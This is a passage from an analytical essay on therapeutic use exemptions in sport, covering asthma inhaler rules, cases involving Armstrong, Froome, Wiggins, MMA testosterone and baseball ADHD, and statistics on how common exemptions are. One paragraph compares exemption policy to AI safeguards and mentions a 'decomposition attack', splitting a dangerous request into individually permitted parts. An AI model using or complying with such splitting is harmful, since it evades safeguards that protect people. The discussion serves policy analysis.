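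The procedure also did not give WADA a full count of the athletes who used it. Anti-doping organisations had to pass on only the notifications of international-level athletes, so the rest stayed in national files. That is a serious weakness in a system that depends on later checks, because it was an unexpected rise in notifications that had alerted the IOC in 2000.

For several years, the IOC and WADA had different rules for athletes with asthma. The international athletics federation had copied the IOC's tests in 2003, according to Chadwick, but in sports that followed only WADA's minimum, an asthmatic could compete all season on a notification and then need an airway test for the Olympics. WADA asked the IOC to explain the difference, which was part of the reason for a conference on asthma in January 2008. The conference decided to keep the tests. Two of the three doctors from 1991 took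 part, and the IOC's consensus statement on asthma in elite athletes (2008) lists Ljungqvist as chairman and Fitch as a participant.

According to Fitch and Anderson, WADA then followed the IOC's lead. Its revised standard dropped the abbreviated exemption from 1 January 2009. An athlete with asthma now needed a file containing her medical history, a report of a clinical examination and the results of lung tests, including a provocation test if her airways did not respond to a bronchodilator.

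WADA required only athletes in an international federation's testing pool, who are the most closely monitored, to submit the file and get approval before using the drug. For others, sports bodies could choose to wait until a doping test detected it and then consider a retroactive exemption. But an athlete without adequate lung tests could not get one, and her positive result would become a doping offence. The scheme left committees with far fewer files to read, but each athlete still bore the cost of the lung tests.

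In the same revision, WADA demanded more proof for one kind of asthma drug but almost none for another, inhaled corticosteroids. Athletes only had to declare that they used them. The same applied to corticosteroids injected into a joint, though WADA later tightened the rules on injections.

### Changing the ban instead

The stricter rules for inhalers were fully in force for one year. From January 2010, WADA allowed athletes to inhale salbutamol and salmeterol without an exemption. It had noticed that almost every athlete whose sample contained salbutamol in the preceding years already had an exemption. The procedure was producing thousands of pages of medical evidence but leading to very few doping cases.

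The timing was unlucky for athletes who had followed the rules. The Vancouver Winter Games were a few weeks away, and Fitch reports that nearly every athlete who needed an exemption had obtained it by 1 January. Less diligent athletes may have fared better, because abbreviated exemptions issued before 2009 could remain valid until 31 December 2009. An athlete whose exemption lasted until then could go straight from a doctor's notification to needing no exemption, without ever taking an airway test.

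At first WADA still wanted athletes to declare their inhalers. IDSF, the international dancesport federation, told its members that not declaring one would not count as a doping violation, though an anti-doping organisation could impose some other consequence. In 2012 WADA also stopped requiring an exemption for inhaled formoterol.

WADA kept salbutamol on the Prohibited List but narrowed the ban so that it no longer covered ordinary treatment. It could do this because the drug's effects depend on the dose and how it is taken, and athletes with asthma rarely need the amounts that would help someone cheat. Swallowed salbutamol can increase strength. *Performance-Enhancing Effects of Inhaled Medications* finds only minimal effects on performance at normal inhaled doses, but high doses improve muscle strength and short bursts of power.

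No one can monitor an athlete's inhaler use for 24 hours, so WADA enforces the dose limit through a urine threshold of 1,000 nanograms per millilitre. The 2009 system required every athlete with asthma to have proof in advance, but now only the few with unusual test results need it.

The threshold can still lead testers to the wrong conclusion. People's bodies process salbutamol differently, and heavy use of an inhaler can leave as much of it in the urine as tablets do, so an athlete must have a chance to explain a high result. A low result doesn't prove that an athlete followed the rules either, since she might have taken a large dose in training and given a sample only after most of it had left her body.

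WADA has also adjusted the dose rule. In 2021 an athlete could take up to 800 micrograms in any twelve hours, including all of it just before a race. The present limit of 600 in any eight hours reduces the largest single dose from about eight puffs of a typical inhaler to six. The daily maximum is still 1,600, so athletes with severe symptoms have lost little.

Separate limits for each drug also allow athletes to combine drugs without exceeding any limit. *Exercise and asthma* describes an experiment in which athletes took salbutamol, formoterol and salmeterol together, each within WADA's limit. Their thigh muscles became slightly stronger and they sprinted slightly better on a swimming machine, but they were no faster in an exhausting 110-metre swim. Because WADA permitted each dose individually, no exemption committee would have seen the three prescriptions together.

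### Stronger proof or a narrower ban

When too many people claim an exemption, rule-makers can demand better evidence from each applicant or narrow the ban so that fewer people need to apply. Anti-doping bodies tried both with salbutamol within a decade, which makes it an unusually good test of the choice. Requiring airway tests improved treatment but left more athletes with permission than before. Banning the drug only above a dose limit removed most of the applications while still restricting the kind of use that might give an advantage.

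A narrower ban is not always better. WADA could draw its line for salbutamol because the risky use differs from the ordinary one in a quantity that a laboratory can measure. This is harder with testosterone, because the body makes it naturally and an athlete who needs replacement may gain an advantage from a dose close to the one that restores him to health. Catlin and colleagues call testosterone the most contentious exemption of all, and describe how committees responded by requiring stronger proof: documented disease, an independent referee's opinion and strict monitoring. The rules can also treat two similar medicines differently. Terbutaline is an inhaled beta-2 agonist like salbutamol, yet in 2015 athletes still needed objective lung tests to use it.

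Narrowing a ban has another drawback, which the doctors on the asthma panel recognized. Once athletes no longer had to prove they had asthma, nobody had to test their lungs, and a wrong diagnosis could again go unnoticed. Fitch and Anderson hoped that team doctors would keep testing anyway. Chadwick went further in 2012 and argued that Olympic athletes should still have to demonstrate asthma before using these inhalers.

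AI companies have the same choice between narrowing a ban and granting exemptions from it. Anthropic narrowed its ban when it let everyday health questions through to Fable 5, and few patients would want to apply for permission to ask them. Professional virology is more like testosterone, because no equivalent of the urine test can tell a legitimate request from a dangerous one afterwards. Wybitul's decomposition attack resembles the experiment with three inhalers, so a company that sets a limit for each request would also need to check what the requests add up to.

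## How have athletes, doctors and officials abused exemptions?

An exemption depends on an honest applicant, an honest doctor and a careful reviewer. In five cases from cycling, mixed martial arts and baseball, at least one of these was missing or came under suspicion. Investigators established outright fraud in only one case. In the others, the athletes mostly had valid permission, and the dispute is about whether they should have received it. The cases matter for AI because a company that asks for proof of need will receive similar letters, certificates and case histories from people who want the request approved.

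### A prescription written after the test

In July 1999 the American cyclist Lance Armstrong won the first of his seven Tour de France titles, all of which he lost in 2012 for doping. At the start of the 1999 race, cycling's world governing body, the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), told the teams that it would begin testing for corticosteroids. Its rules allowed riders to use these drugs in some forms, including skin creams and inhalers, and a rider could prove such use with a prescription, which in effect served as the exemption.

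The rider also had to list the drug on the form he filled in at the test. Article 43 of the UCI's rules required the UCI to sanction a rider if the laboratory found a restricted drug he had not listed, even if he produced a medical certificate afterwards.

Four of the 15 samples Armstrong gave during the race contained corticosteroids, the first of them taken on 4 July. The medicines section of that day's form contained only the French word for "nil". He then supplied a prescription, dated 3 July, for a corticosteroid cream, which described his use of the cream in the past tense.

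Emma O'Reilly's account appears in USADA's Reasoned Decision of 2012. She testified that while she was giving Armstrong a massage, he and team officials agreed to have the team doctor backdate a prescription for a saddle sore. She understood from Armstrong that the drug had come from an injection a few weeks earlier. Armstrong blamed the cream when a legal panel questioned him, in testimony that 3 Wire Sports reproduces, but he confirmed in a television interview in January 2013 that the certificate came after the positive test. He has also admitted that he took the drug only to improve his performance.

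The fraud by the rider and his doctor is therefore well proved, but what the officials knew is less certain. The UCI later set up the Cycling Independent Reform Commission (CIRC) to examine its own past. In 2015 CIRC reported witness statements that senior UCI officials had contacted Armstrong's entourage after the positive test and advised it to produce a certificate. CIRC concluded that the UCI had broken Article 43 and that the backdating should have been obvious. Armstrong was one of 26 riders who tested positive for corticosteroids during that Tour. All 26 supplied certificates, and the same UCI official authorised every one. CIRC established that three of the riders had declared nothing on their forms, and the UCI did not sanction them.

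An article on verbruggen.ch, the website of Hein Verbruggen, the UCI's president at the time, disputes these conclusions. It denies that anyone could see in 1999 that the prescription was backdated, and notes that the French anti-doping authority also found no offence.

A few months before the race, Verbruggen had defended the UCI's leniency towards Laurent Brochard, the 1997 world champion. Brochard had tested positive for lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and the UCI had accepted a backdated certificate from him. "And even if it is backdated, what does that change?" Verbruggen asked a French magazine.

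The UCI's lawyer argued that officials should not apply Article 43 blindly when they knew the result would be unjust. Forgetting to fill in a line on a form doesn't make a sick rider a cheat. But an official who reads a certificate after a positive test can't tell a forgetful rider from a dishonest one. The form was the only evidence a rider had to give before he knew his result, and the UCI chose to ignore it. CIRC pointed out that the UCI could have changed the rule if it thought it was unfair.

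Today a rider in Armstrong's position would need a retroactive exemption, which requires a full medical file. A willing doctor could still invent the file, but forging a medical history is much harder than forging a single note.

### One doctor's signature

Chris Froome, the British rider who had won the 2013 Tour de France for Team Sky, missed a race in April 2014 because of a chest infection. He then fell ill at the Tour de Romandie, a stage race in Switzerland. His team doctor applied for an exemption to let him take 40 milligrams of prednisolone a day, a corticosteroid taken by mouth. The UCI granted it on 29 April, and Froome won the race.

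Before that summer's Tour, the French newspaper *Le Journal du Dimanche* alleged that the UCI's scientific adviser, Mario Zorzoli, had approved Froome's application without sending his file to a TUE committee, according to Cyclingnews' *UCI fast-tracked Froome TUE request at Tour de Romandie*. The newspaper also alleged that the UCI had no such committee and that WADA had asked the UCI to correct this, according to a translation by The Inner Ring.

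The UCI replied that it had relied on a documented medical history, followed its usual procedure, and entered the exemption in WADA's database, where WADA could see it. WADA was satisfied that the UCI had followed the rules, according to Cyclingnews' *WADA support Chris Froome TUE decision*. The rules stated only that a committee "should" include at least three physicians, which makes WADA's conclusion less surprising.

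Yet the UCI also announced that all exemption decisions would go through its TUE committee from then on, as quoted in Cyclingnews' *All TUE requests will now pass through a committee, says UCI*. It would hardly have needed to say so if they had all gone through a committee before, so the allegation about procedure was probably right. WADA's conclusion that no rule was broken could also be right. None of this suggests that Froome was not ill or that a full committee would have refused him.

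A simple calculation suggests that relying on a lone approver matters even if his decisions are sound. Suppose a physician wrongly approves one bad application in five. If three such physicians make their mistakes independently and decide by majority, they will approve only about one bad application in ten. In practice the true benefit is smaller, because they all read the same file and a good forgery may fool all three. A committee also protects its members from pressure, whereas a doctor who decides alone in the middle of a race has to refuse a famous rider's team by himself.

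Zorzoli, who approved exemptions of this kind, may have felt that pressure. Pat McQuaid, a former UCI president, recalled Zorzoli telling him that some riders who hoped to win big races were taking corticosteroids under exemptions that Zorzoli did not think were genuine. This account relies on McQuaid's memory of a private conversation.

### A real illness and a powerful drug

Zorzoli also approved three exemptions for Froome's teammate Bradley Wiggins, who won the Tour in 2012. They allowed Wiggins to take triamcinolone for asthma and pollen allergies. The laboratory had found the same corticosteroid in Armstrong's urine. Wiggins received the exemptions shortly before the Tours of 2011 and 2012 and the 2013 Giro d'Italia, Italy's equivalent of the Tour. The public learned of them in 2016, when hackers leaked athletes' medical files.

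The House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee investigated the case. Its report, *Combatting doping in sport* (2018), is the fullest public account, though it mistakenly calls Zorzoli a WADA doctor. The committee asked whether Wiggins needed such a powerful drug for his asthma. It did not dispute that he had the condition, which doctors said affects 30 to 40% of elite cyclists.

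Several doctors thought that few athletes would need triamcinolone for asthma. Some said that a patient who needs it is probably not managing the condition well, and that doctors should keep such drugs for emergencies. They cited Britain's Olympic swimmers, 70% of whom had asthma but none of whom needed an exemption. Brian Lipworth, a professor of respiratory medicine, called prescribing triamcinolone for asthma "utterly bonkers", because other treatments work as well and have milder side effects.

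Cyclists have another reason to want triamcinolone: it can reduce fat quickly, and a rider's speed on a mountain road depends heavily on his power relative to his weight. David Millar, a British rider who served a ban for doping, wrote that he took it twice to improve his performance and became lighter than ever without losing power. One doctor told CIRC that losing four kilograms in four weeks would improve a rider's power-to-weight ratio by 7%. That figure is right for a rider who starts at about 61 kilograms and keeps all his power. For a rider who ended at Wiggins's racing weight of about 70 kilograms, the gain would be a little under 6%, which is still very large in professional racing.

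In March 2018 the MPs concluded that Team Sky had used triamcinolone to prepare Wiggins, and possibly riders supporting him, for the 2012 Tour. They believed the purpose was to improve his power-to-weight ratio and "not to treat medical need". They also found that his exemption had allowed him to benefit from the drug during the race. They said the team had crossed an ethical line it had drawn for itself, but had not violated the anti-doping code.

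Much of the evidence about Team Sky's use of exemptions came from people the MPs did not name. One source said that Wiggins and a small group of riders trained apart from the team and took corticosteroids to lose weight before the main races. Another, who had held a senior post at Team Sky, believed that the team used exemptions "tactically". Shane Sutton, who had coached Wiggins, wrote that what Wiggins was doing was "unethical but not against the rules". Sutton was named and close to events, but he had his own reputation to protect, since the former senior Team Sky source had accused him of bullying the team's doctor.

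The MPs' suggestion that Wiggins might have had the drug up to nine times is weaker. They reached that figure by combining two statements. Team Sky said it had given its riders fewer than ten doses between 2010 and 2013, and its doctor, Richard Freeman, could remember treating only one rider with the drug. Three of the doses fell under the exemptions, and Wiggins confirmed he had received others out of competition, but nobody has published a record of how many.

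Wiggins and Team Sky rejected the findings, as DW's *British parliamentary doping report slams Wiggins, Sky* (2018) reported. In a statement published by road.cc, Wiggins denied ever using a drug without medical need. He had earlier said that the treatment only put him back on a level playing field. The team rejected what it called an allegation of "widespread triamcinolone use", according to Cycling Weekly's *Combatting Doping in Sport report says Team Sky 'crossed an ethical line'*.

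Another allegation remains unproved. In June 2011, two weeks before Wiggins received his first exemption, a British Cycling coach carried a sealed package from Manchester to Freeman at a race in France. Someone told UK Anti-Doping, the national agency, that it contained triamcinolone, which Wiggins could not have used legally at the race. Freeman said it contained Fluimucil, a permitted drug for clearing mucus. The agency could neither confirm nor refute his account. British Cycling had no record of the package, and Freeman had kept Wiggins's medical records, without a backup, on a laptop that was stolen in 2014. Investigators needed those records to settle the allegation, and Wiggins would have needed them to clear his name if he was innocent.

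If the MPs were right, the exemption should have failed two of the four criteria, because a reasonable permitted alternative existed and the drug did more than return Wiggins to normal health. The second criterion is hard to enforce because teams and committees can understand "normal" differently. Sutton said that if an athlete was 95% ready and an exemption could get him to 100%, "of course you would in them days". The MPs thought the system had made the same mistake by assessing need against an athlete's peak condition instead of ordinary health.

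Much of the alleged misuse needed no exemption, because WADA banned the drug only in competition. A rider could take it in training to lose weight, so the MPs asked WADA to ban corticosteroids completely. The UCI said the MPs' report supported its own concerns about exemptions for these drugs.

WADA chose a narrower rule. On 1 January 2022 it banned all in-competition injections of glucocorticoids, the group of corticosteroids that includes triamcinolone. Until then, athletes could have an injection into a joint without an exemption, but not one into a muscle. A rider who tested positive could therefore claim that the drug came from an injection for a sore knee, much as Armstrong attributed it to treatment for a saddle sore. The new rule removes that excuse. It also makes injections in training riskier, since WADA advises athletes to wait 60 days after an injection of triamcinolone into a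 muscle before competing.

However, the rule would not have stopped Wiggins's exemptions, because he applied for them to use a treatment that was already banned in competition. A rider can also still use triamcinolone early in the season and race without it in July. Review by a full committee and clearer medical guidelines, which the MPs welcomed, are more relevant to a case like Wiggins's.

### An illness that doping can cause

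In mixed martial arts, people argued about why athletes had become ill. Some of the state athletic commissions that regulated fighters in the United States granted testosterone exemptions to men with hypogonadism, a condition in which the body makes too little testosterone. Earlier use of anabolic steroids can cause this condition.

At least 15 mixed martial arts fighters received testosterone exemptions in five years, according to an ESPN investigation that PJ Media (2014) quotes. That was fewer than one in a thousand of the more than 20,000 professional fighters in the sport during that time, but the exemptions were concentrated near the top. Dana White, president of the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), the sport's largest promoter, tried to play down ESPN's report by saying that only five of his 500 or so fighters, or 1%, had one, as MMA Payout (2014) recounts. At the same rate, about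 59 of the 5,892 men at the London Olympics would have had testosterone exemptions. The IOC granted none, according to the ESPN figures in BJPENN.COM News's *ESPN Feature Details UFC's Troubling Involvement In TRT* (2014).

The gap has possible innocent explanations. Fighters lose a lot of weight quickly before a bout and train very hard, and either might lower their testosterone. Sports Illustrated (2012) found the first explanation unconvincing because Olympic wrestlers cut weight too, yet testosterone exemptions were extremely rare among Olympic athletes. The magazine also argued that men with true hypogonadism should feel too tired and weak to overtrain. Don Catlin, one of the three doctors who wrote the IOC's first criteria in 1991, told the magazine that Olympic reviewers did not approve testosterone.

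A more likely reason for the difference is that the state commissions asked for less. Nevada later released some of its files, and Combat Sports Law's *The TRT Papers* (2016) describes them. One fighter told the commission that he had a diagnosed condition with "chronically low" testosterone, but he went on fighting after the exemptions ended. Another had apparently received exemptions, or at least disclosed his testosterone use, in Nevada and six other states. The first fighter's later career makes it doubtful that he needed the drug to fight, though he may still have been ill and felt worse competing untreated.

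On 27 February 2014 the Nevada Athletic Commission voted unanimously to end exemptions for testosterone. Commission doctors testified that earlier drug use had caused many cases of low testosterone in fighters, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Athletic commission closes loophole on testosterone treatments*. They were speaking of fighters in general and did not show that any particular fighter had doped. A few weeks earlier, a physicians' association had warned that unmerited testosterone use endangered opponents as well as users (Associated Press, 2014), a concern that applies less to cycling and baseball.

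Nevada had granted six of these exemptions in all, and the vote cancelled the two still in force. The commission also stopped recognising exemptions from other states. The UFC adopted the same policy for the foreign events it regulated itself, and California and Brazil also ended the exemptions. The Nevada Athletic Commission's *Drugs Medications* still tells fighters that the commission will not consider an application for one.

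The ban was quick and clear, but it treats all patients alike. A man who lost both testicles to cancer obviously needs testosterone for a reason unrelated to doping, yet he can't fight in Nevada while taking it.

Sports under the World Anti-Doping Code had found a way to keep the exemption for such men. Their criterion on earlier doping is hard to apply directly, because a committee can rarely find out what an applicant injected ten years ago. USADA's *Androgen Deficiency Male Hypogonadism Testosterone Checklist* therefore requires proof of a specific physical cause, such as a genetic disorder, a pituitary tumour or the surgical removal of the testicles. A low hormone level without such a cause does not qualify, even if a physician has prescribed treatment in line with normal medical practice. The committee only has to decide whether the man has a condition that would explain his low testosterone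 whether or not he doped. Some honest men whose doctors can't find a cause will be refused an exemption, but far fewer than under Nevada's rule.

### A diagnosis that is easy to obtain

A doctor can confirm the loss of a testicle by examination, but doctors diagnose ADHD mainly from what patients and their families report, and adults can learn which answers lead to a diagnosis.

Major League Baseball began testing for amphetamines in 2006. Players had long used them to stay alert through a 162-game season. Adderall, a common ADHD medicine, is a mixture of amphetamine salts, so a player with an exemption could take the kind of drug the league had just banned. Major League Baseball's *Therapeutic Use Exemption Summary Statistics for 2006 and 2007* gives the following figures.

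| | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Players subject to testing | 1,356 | 1,354 |
| Exemptions for ADHD medicines | 28 | 103 |
| Exemptions for all medicines | 35 | 111 |
| Applications not granted, all medicines | 0 | 13 |

The share of baseball players with an ADHD exemption rose from 2.1% to 7.6% in one year. George Mitchell, a former senator whom baseball had hired to investigate steroid use, asked for the number of exemptions, but the league refused, citing confidentiality, according to the Los Angeles Times' *When drugs put game in focus*. The league gave the figures to Congress only when it faced a possible subpoena.

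At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in January 2008, Congressman John Tierney said that baseball players were using ADHD medicines at almost eight times the normal adult rate. Donald Fehr, who led the players' union, suspected that young adults took such medicines more often than adults in general. Bud Selig, baseball's commissioner, pointed out that two doctors had to agree, the one who prescribed the drug and the league's independent administrator. He thought the rate was only a little higher than in the general population, but admitted that the increase "needs to be dissected".

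Tierney's comparison probably overstated the anomaly. Baseball players are fairly young men, and baseball's management later argued that ADHD is more common in that group than in the population as a whole (Associated Press, 2010). The right comparison would be with other men of the same age.

Age can't explain the increase, though, because the players were about as young in 2006 as in 2007. There are innocent explanations. Some players may already have had prescriptions and taken a year to learn that they needed permission. Others may have had undiagnosed ADHD and seen a doctor only when they could no longer take amphetamines without risk. Less innocently, players who missed the banned pills may have gone looking for a diagnosis. The league's totals are consistent with all three explanations, and nobody at the hearing identified a player who had faked his symptoms, so abuse in this case is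 a reasonable suspicion but unproven.

Baseball still tightened its review in 2008. It stopped accepting prescriptions from team doctors, refused exemptions to players who had already tested positive, and required an investigation of each applicant's medical records. Rejecting team doctors' prescriptions was sensible because those doctors work for an employer that gains when players perform better.

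The stricter process had little immediate effect on the totals. Blum (2009) reported in *MLB* that nearly 8% of players had permission to take ADHD medicines in 2008, and Gary Wadler, an anti-doping physician, said there seemed to be "an epidemic of ADD in major league baseball". Baseball granted 106 ADHD exemptions in 2008, 108 in 2009 and 105 in 2010, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). As with the airway tests for Olympic athletes, this might mean that most applicants were ill, or that their doctors had learned what reviewers wanted to see. The total had fallen to 54 by 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Exemptions for ADHD drugs in MLB drop to record-low 54*.

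Baseball now has an expert panel on ADHD. According to the MLB Players Association's page *Therapeutic Use Exemption (TUE)*, new applicants don't automatically need a neuropsychological evaluation, which tests attention, memory and similar abilities, but the panel can ask for one after reading the file. This spares players with a long, well-documented history an extra examination and lets the panel examine more closely those whose diagnosis is recent or thinly supported.

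### The failures and their repairs

Regulators abolished the exemption only in mixed martial arts. In cycling and baseball, they changed the evidence required, the reviewers or the scope of the ban.

| Failure | Case | Criterion or safeguard defeated | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials accepted paperwork created after a positive test | Armstrong, 1999 | A diagnosed condition that requires the drug | Limited grounds for retroactive exemptions, and a full medical file |
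| One doctor reportedly decided alone | Froome, 2014 | Review by several physicians; no evidence that he failed any of the four criteria | The UCI sends every decision to its TUE committee |
| A real illness, but allegedly a stronger drug than it required | Wiggins, 2011–2013 | No reasonable permitted alternative, and no gain beyond normal health | Clearer medical guidelines and committee review; from 2022, a ban on all glucocorticoid injections in competition |
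| Earlier doping may have caused the illness | Testosterone in mixed martial arts, until 2014 | A need that does not result from earlier doping | Nevada ended the exemption; Code sports require proof of a physical cause |
| A diagnosis that depends largely on what the patient reports | ADHD in baseball, 2006–2007 | A diagnosed condition, supported by clinical evidence | No prescriptions from team doctors, checks of medical records and an expert panel |

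## How common are exemptions, and do they give an advantage?

Armstrong's backdated prescription and the cases that followed show how an exemption can go wrong, but they are too few to show how often that happens. One test for widespread abuse is whether athletes with exemptions win more than athletes without them.

Vernec and Healy (2020), in *Prevalence of therapeutic use exemptions at the Olympic Games*, made this comparison for the winter Games of 2010, 2014 and 2018 and the summer Games of 2012 and 2016. The two, who both work for WADA, matched the exemptions in its database with the IOC's results. They left out team events because it is unclear how one athlete's exemption affects a team's result. The individual events had 15,361 competitors, counting athletes again at each Games they attended. The study counts each event entry separately because about a fifth of these competitors entered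 more than one event and so had more than one chance of a medal.

| | With an exemption | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 181 | 19,958 |
| Medals | 21 | 2,041 |
| Medals per 100 entries | 11.6 | 10.2 |

Athletes with an exemption accounted for 0.9% of entries and 1.0% of medals. An entry with an exemption was 13% more likely to end in a medal (risk ratio 1.13, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.65), but the results are compatible with anything from a 27% lower chance of a medal to a 65% higher one.

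Team wealth probably explains part of the small difference. Athletes from countries that sent more than 250 competitors to the five Games held exemptions in 1.1% of entries, compared with 0.3% for countries that sent fewer than 50. A rich team has better doctors and coaches, so its athletes are more likely to get a diagnosis and more likely to win. When Vernec and Healy adjusted for team size, the ratio fell to 1.07, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.56.

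### How large an advantage could the study miss?

If exemptions made no difference, their holders would be expected to win 18 or 19 medals from 181 entries, and they won 21. But luck could easily move the total by eight in either direction, so a standard statistical test would detect an advantage only if they had won at least about 27. The table below gives the chance of reaching that threshold for advantages of different sizes. These rough estimates treat every entry as independent and ignore differences between countries.

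| True increase in the chance of a medal | Medals expected for exemption holders | Chance that the study detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 7% |
| 25% | 23 | 23% |
| 50% | 28 | 60% |
| 75% | 32 | 87% |

Vernec and Healy themselves put the chance of detecting a 75% increase at 84%. They argue that such calculations call for larger samples than necessary, because they had used all the valid data on exemptions and results. That is fair if the question is what happened at those five Games, but they are a small sample for judging whether exemptions help athletes in general. An 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase would require about 7,000 entries with an exemption, which would take nearly 200 Olympic Games at this rate.

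An advantage that small would have changed few results, though. It would have given exemption holders about two extra medals over the five Games.

The average could also hide a larger advantage from one type of drug, because the study combines very different drugs. Beta-2 agonists accounted for 93 of the 215 exemptions, glucocorticoids for 47, stimulants for 25 and insulin for 15. There were none for beta-blockers, as the two shooters' cases would suggest. If glucocorticoids, the drugs at issue in the Wiggins case, doubled an athlete's chance of a medal and the other drugs had no effect, the overall ratio would be about 1.26, well inside the confidence interval.

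The study also has problems that a larger sample would not fix. It compares athletes who have an illness and a treatment with athletes who mostly have neither. A ratio near one would be expected if the drug merely restores normal health, but it would also appear if the drug gave a large boost to athletes whose illness otherwise held them back. An athlete who qualified for the Games only because of an exemption would enter the data as a fairly ordinary Olympian. The study also counts an athlete whose exemption expired the day before the opening ceremony as having none, even if she had trained on the drug for months.

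Other biases push the ratio up. Vernec and Healy cite a study by McKenzie and Fitch, which found that athletes with exemptions for inhaled beta-2 agonists at the 2002 to 2010 Games were more likely to win medals. Hard training can cause asthma and also improves an athlete's chance of a medal, so the inhalers may not have helped.

The medal study therefore makes a very large average advantage unlikely, which helps answer critics who call exemptions legalised doping. But it doesn't support Vernec and Healy's advice that doctors can tell athletes there is no unfair advantage. The International Testing Agency (ITA) is more careful, stating on its dashboard page that no evidence shows an advantage. As in the Austrian shooter's case, though, a lack of good evidence for an advantage doesn't prove that there is none.

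### How many athletes have one?

A second count, *Prevalence of therapeutic use exemptions at the Olympic Games and Paralympic Games* (Vernec, Healy, Banon and colleagues, 2024), covers every competitor at the four Olympic and four Paralympic Games from 2016 to 2022, including those in team sports. It found that 258 of 28,583 Olympians (0.90%) and 272 of 9,852 Paralympians (2.76%) had an exemption. The higher Paralympic rate is unsurprising, since many Paralympians have conditions that need continuing treatment.

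These percentages depend heavily on what WADA bans. In Vernec and Healy's data, the share of winter entries with an exemption fell from 1.7% in 2010 to 0.5% in 2018. This was presumably due to a rule change rather than better health, since WADA had stopped requiring exemptions for the common inhalers, and beta-2 agonist exemptions declined steadily. The percentages also leave out most of the medicine athletes take. *The Essential and Optimal Analgesic and Anti-Inflammatory Medicines for Athletes* examined medication records for 6,155 athletes at the Tokyo and Beijing Games, and its figures show that 36.7% used a drug for pain or inflammation, mostly ordinary tablets that need no exemption.

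The total number of exemptions would not give a rate for sport as a whole. Vernec, Healy and Banon explained in a 2025 summary for the *British Journal of Sports Medicine* that the number of athletes who may be subject to anti-doping rules varies around the world.

On 17 March 2026, ITA announced a public dashboard of the applications it handles for international federations. The dashboard recorded 3,528 applications from 2019 to 2025, according to Athletics Illustrated (2026). ITA's committee approved 2,361 and rejected 75. In another 903 cases, the athlete withdrew the application or did not need an exemption, and most of the rest were still under review. ITA approved 67% of all applications and 97% of those it decided.

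The dashboard shows about 650 applications in 2023 and 850 in 2025, a rise that ITA attributes to more federations joining. Triathlon fits that explanation, since its applications rose from one in 2023 to 34 in 2024 and 43 in 2025, and Triathlon Magazine's *Opening the Black Box* points out that World Triathlon only handed its exemptions to ITA in 2024. ITA's annual statistics give higher totals and a different trend. Applications rose from 800 in 2023 to 1,016 in 2024, according to ITA (2025), then fell to 892 in 2025, according to ITA's annual report. These statistics probably include clients that the dashboard omits, such as event organisers. The dashboard doesn't give the number of athletes in each sport, so it can't be used to check ITA's estimate that 1 to 3% of athletes need an exemption.

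Stimulants are now the drugs for which athletes most often request exemptions. In ITA's figures for 2024, 427 applications involved stimulants and 218 involved glucocorticoids. Hormone and metabolic modulators, a class that includes insulin, accounted for 97, and diuretics and other masking agents for 88.

Approval rates differ widely between organisations. The figures below come from WFDF's *Doping Control Activities Report 2025* (2026), which covers flying disc sports such as ultimate frisbee, and from three national agencies: NADA India's *Therapeutic Use Exemption Statistics from January to December 2024*, CHINADA (2026) for China and AFLD's *Activity Report* (2026) for France. The ITA figures are for comparison.

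| Organisation and year | Applications | Approved | Refused | Approved, of all applications | Approved, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WFDF, 2025 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| ITA, 2024 | 1,016 | 757 | 12 | 75% | 98% |
| NADA India, 2024 | 63 | 37 | 16 | 59% | 70% |
| CHINADA, 2025 | 160 | 53 | – | 33% | – |
| AFLD, 2025 | 283 | about 58 | about 12 | about 20% | 83% |

France looks the strictest when all requests are counted, but fairly generous when only those reviewed by medical experts are. AFLD's experts reviewed 70 of the 283 requests. The agency turned away the rest before review, often because the drug was not banned in the circumstances, and sometimes because the athlete competed internationally and should have applied to a federation. The low overall approval rate is therefore mostly due to athletes misunderstanding the rules. When the experts refused a request,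 the availability of a reasonable permitted alternative was always at least part of the reason they gave.

Many American applications were also neither approved nor denied. In 2025, USADA received 187 applications for stimulants, approved 96 and denied three. It denied six applications for anabolic agents, more than for any other class of substance, which fits the fact that it requires a specific physical cause before it approves testosterone.

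### Baseball's ADHD exemptions now

Baseball's numbers are easier to interpret because they cover a group of roughly known size. The league granted 57 exemptions to players on its clubs' 40-man rosters in 2025, 54 of them for ADHD, according to MLB's *Independent Program Administrator Issues Annual Report* (2025). The 30 clubs have about 1,200 roster places in total, so about 4.5% of players had permission to take an ADHD medicine. The true share is probably a little lower, because more than 1,200 players pass through the rosters in a year. The Associated Press counted 119 ADHD exemptions in 2013, which gives about 10% by the same method.

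Congressman Tierney's 2008 comparison is a poor guide to whether a rate of 4.5% among players is suspicious today. It implied that about 1% of adults took ADHD medicines, and players are still well above that, but doctors now diagnose ADHD in adults much more often than they did then.

The fall since 2013 could mean that reviewers have become stricter, that fewer players seek a diagnosis, or that some now take stimulants without permission. The last explanation has little support. In the year of the 119 exemptions, the league disciplined players over seven positive tests for Adderall, according to MLB's *Independent program administrator issues annual report*. In 2025 it disciplined no one for testing positive for a stimulant. This is weak evidence, because the totals may leave out first positive tests for stimulants, which did not lead to a suspension under the rules that the Los Angeles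 Times described in 2010.

### What athletes believe and do

*Between medical treatment and performance enhancement* (Overbye and Wagner, 2013) surveyed 645 elite Danish athletes from 40 sports, with an average age of 22, and found that 19% had received an exemption at some point. This is about twenty times the Olympic rate, but the Olympic studies count exemptions valid during a Games, while the survey counts any exemption in an athlete's career. Some of the Danish athletes had competed when asthma inhalers still required an exemption. Denmark also had one of the highest rates in Vernec and Healy's data, at 3.3% of entries.

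Among athletes who had received an exemption, 85% thought they needed it to compete on equal terms. Of all respondents, 51% believed athletes in their own sport got exemptions without a medical need, and this belief was especially common in endurance sports. Only 4% thought it would be acceptable to get an exemption without a medical need.

The 51% figure measures suspicion. Athletes can't read their rivals' medical files, and a hundred people who have heard the same rumour about one teammate would all answer yes. Only 43% of invited athletes took part, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The suspicion still matters in itself, because 53% said that being "allowed" to dope through an exemption would be important if they ever wanted to try doping.

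Athletes who had held an exemption were more likely to distrust the system than athletes who had never had one, with more than twice the odds. If 30% of those who had never had one distrusted the system, for instance, twice the odds would mean that about 46% of exemption holders did. Perhaps exemption holders had seen how little evidence a committee required, or had found its decisions arbitrary.

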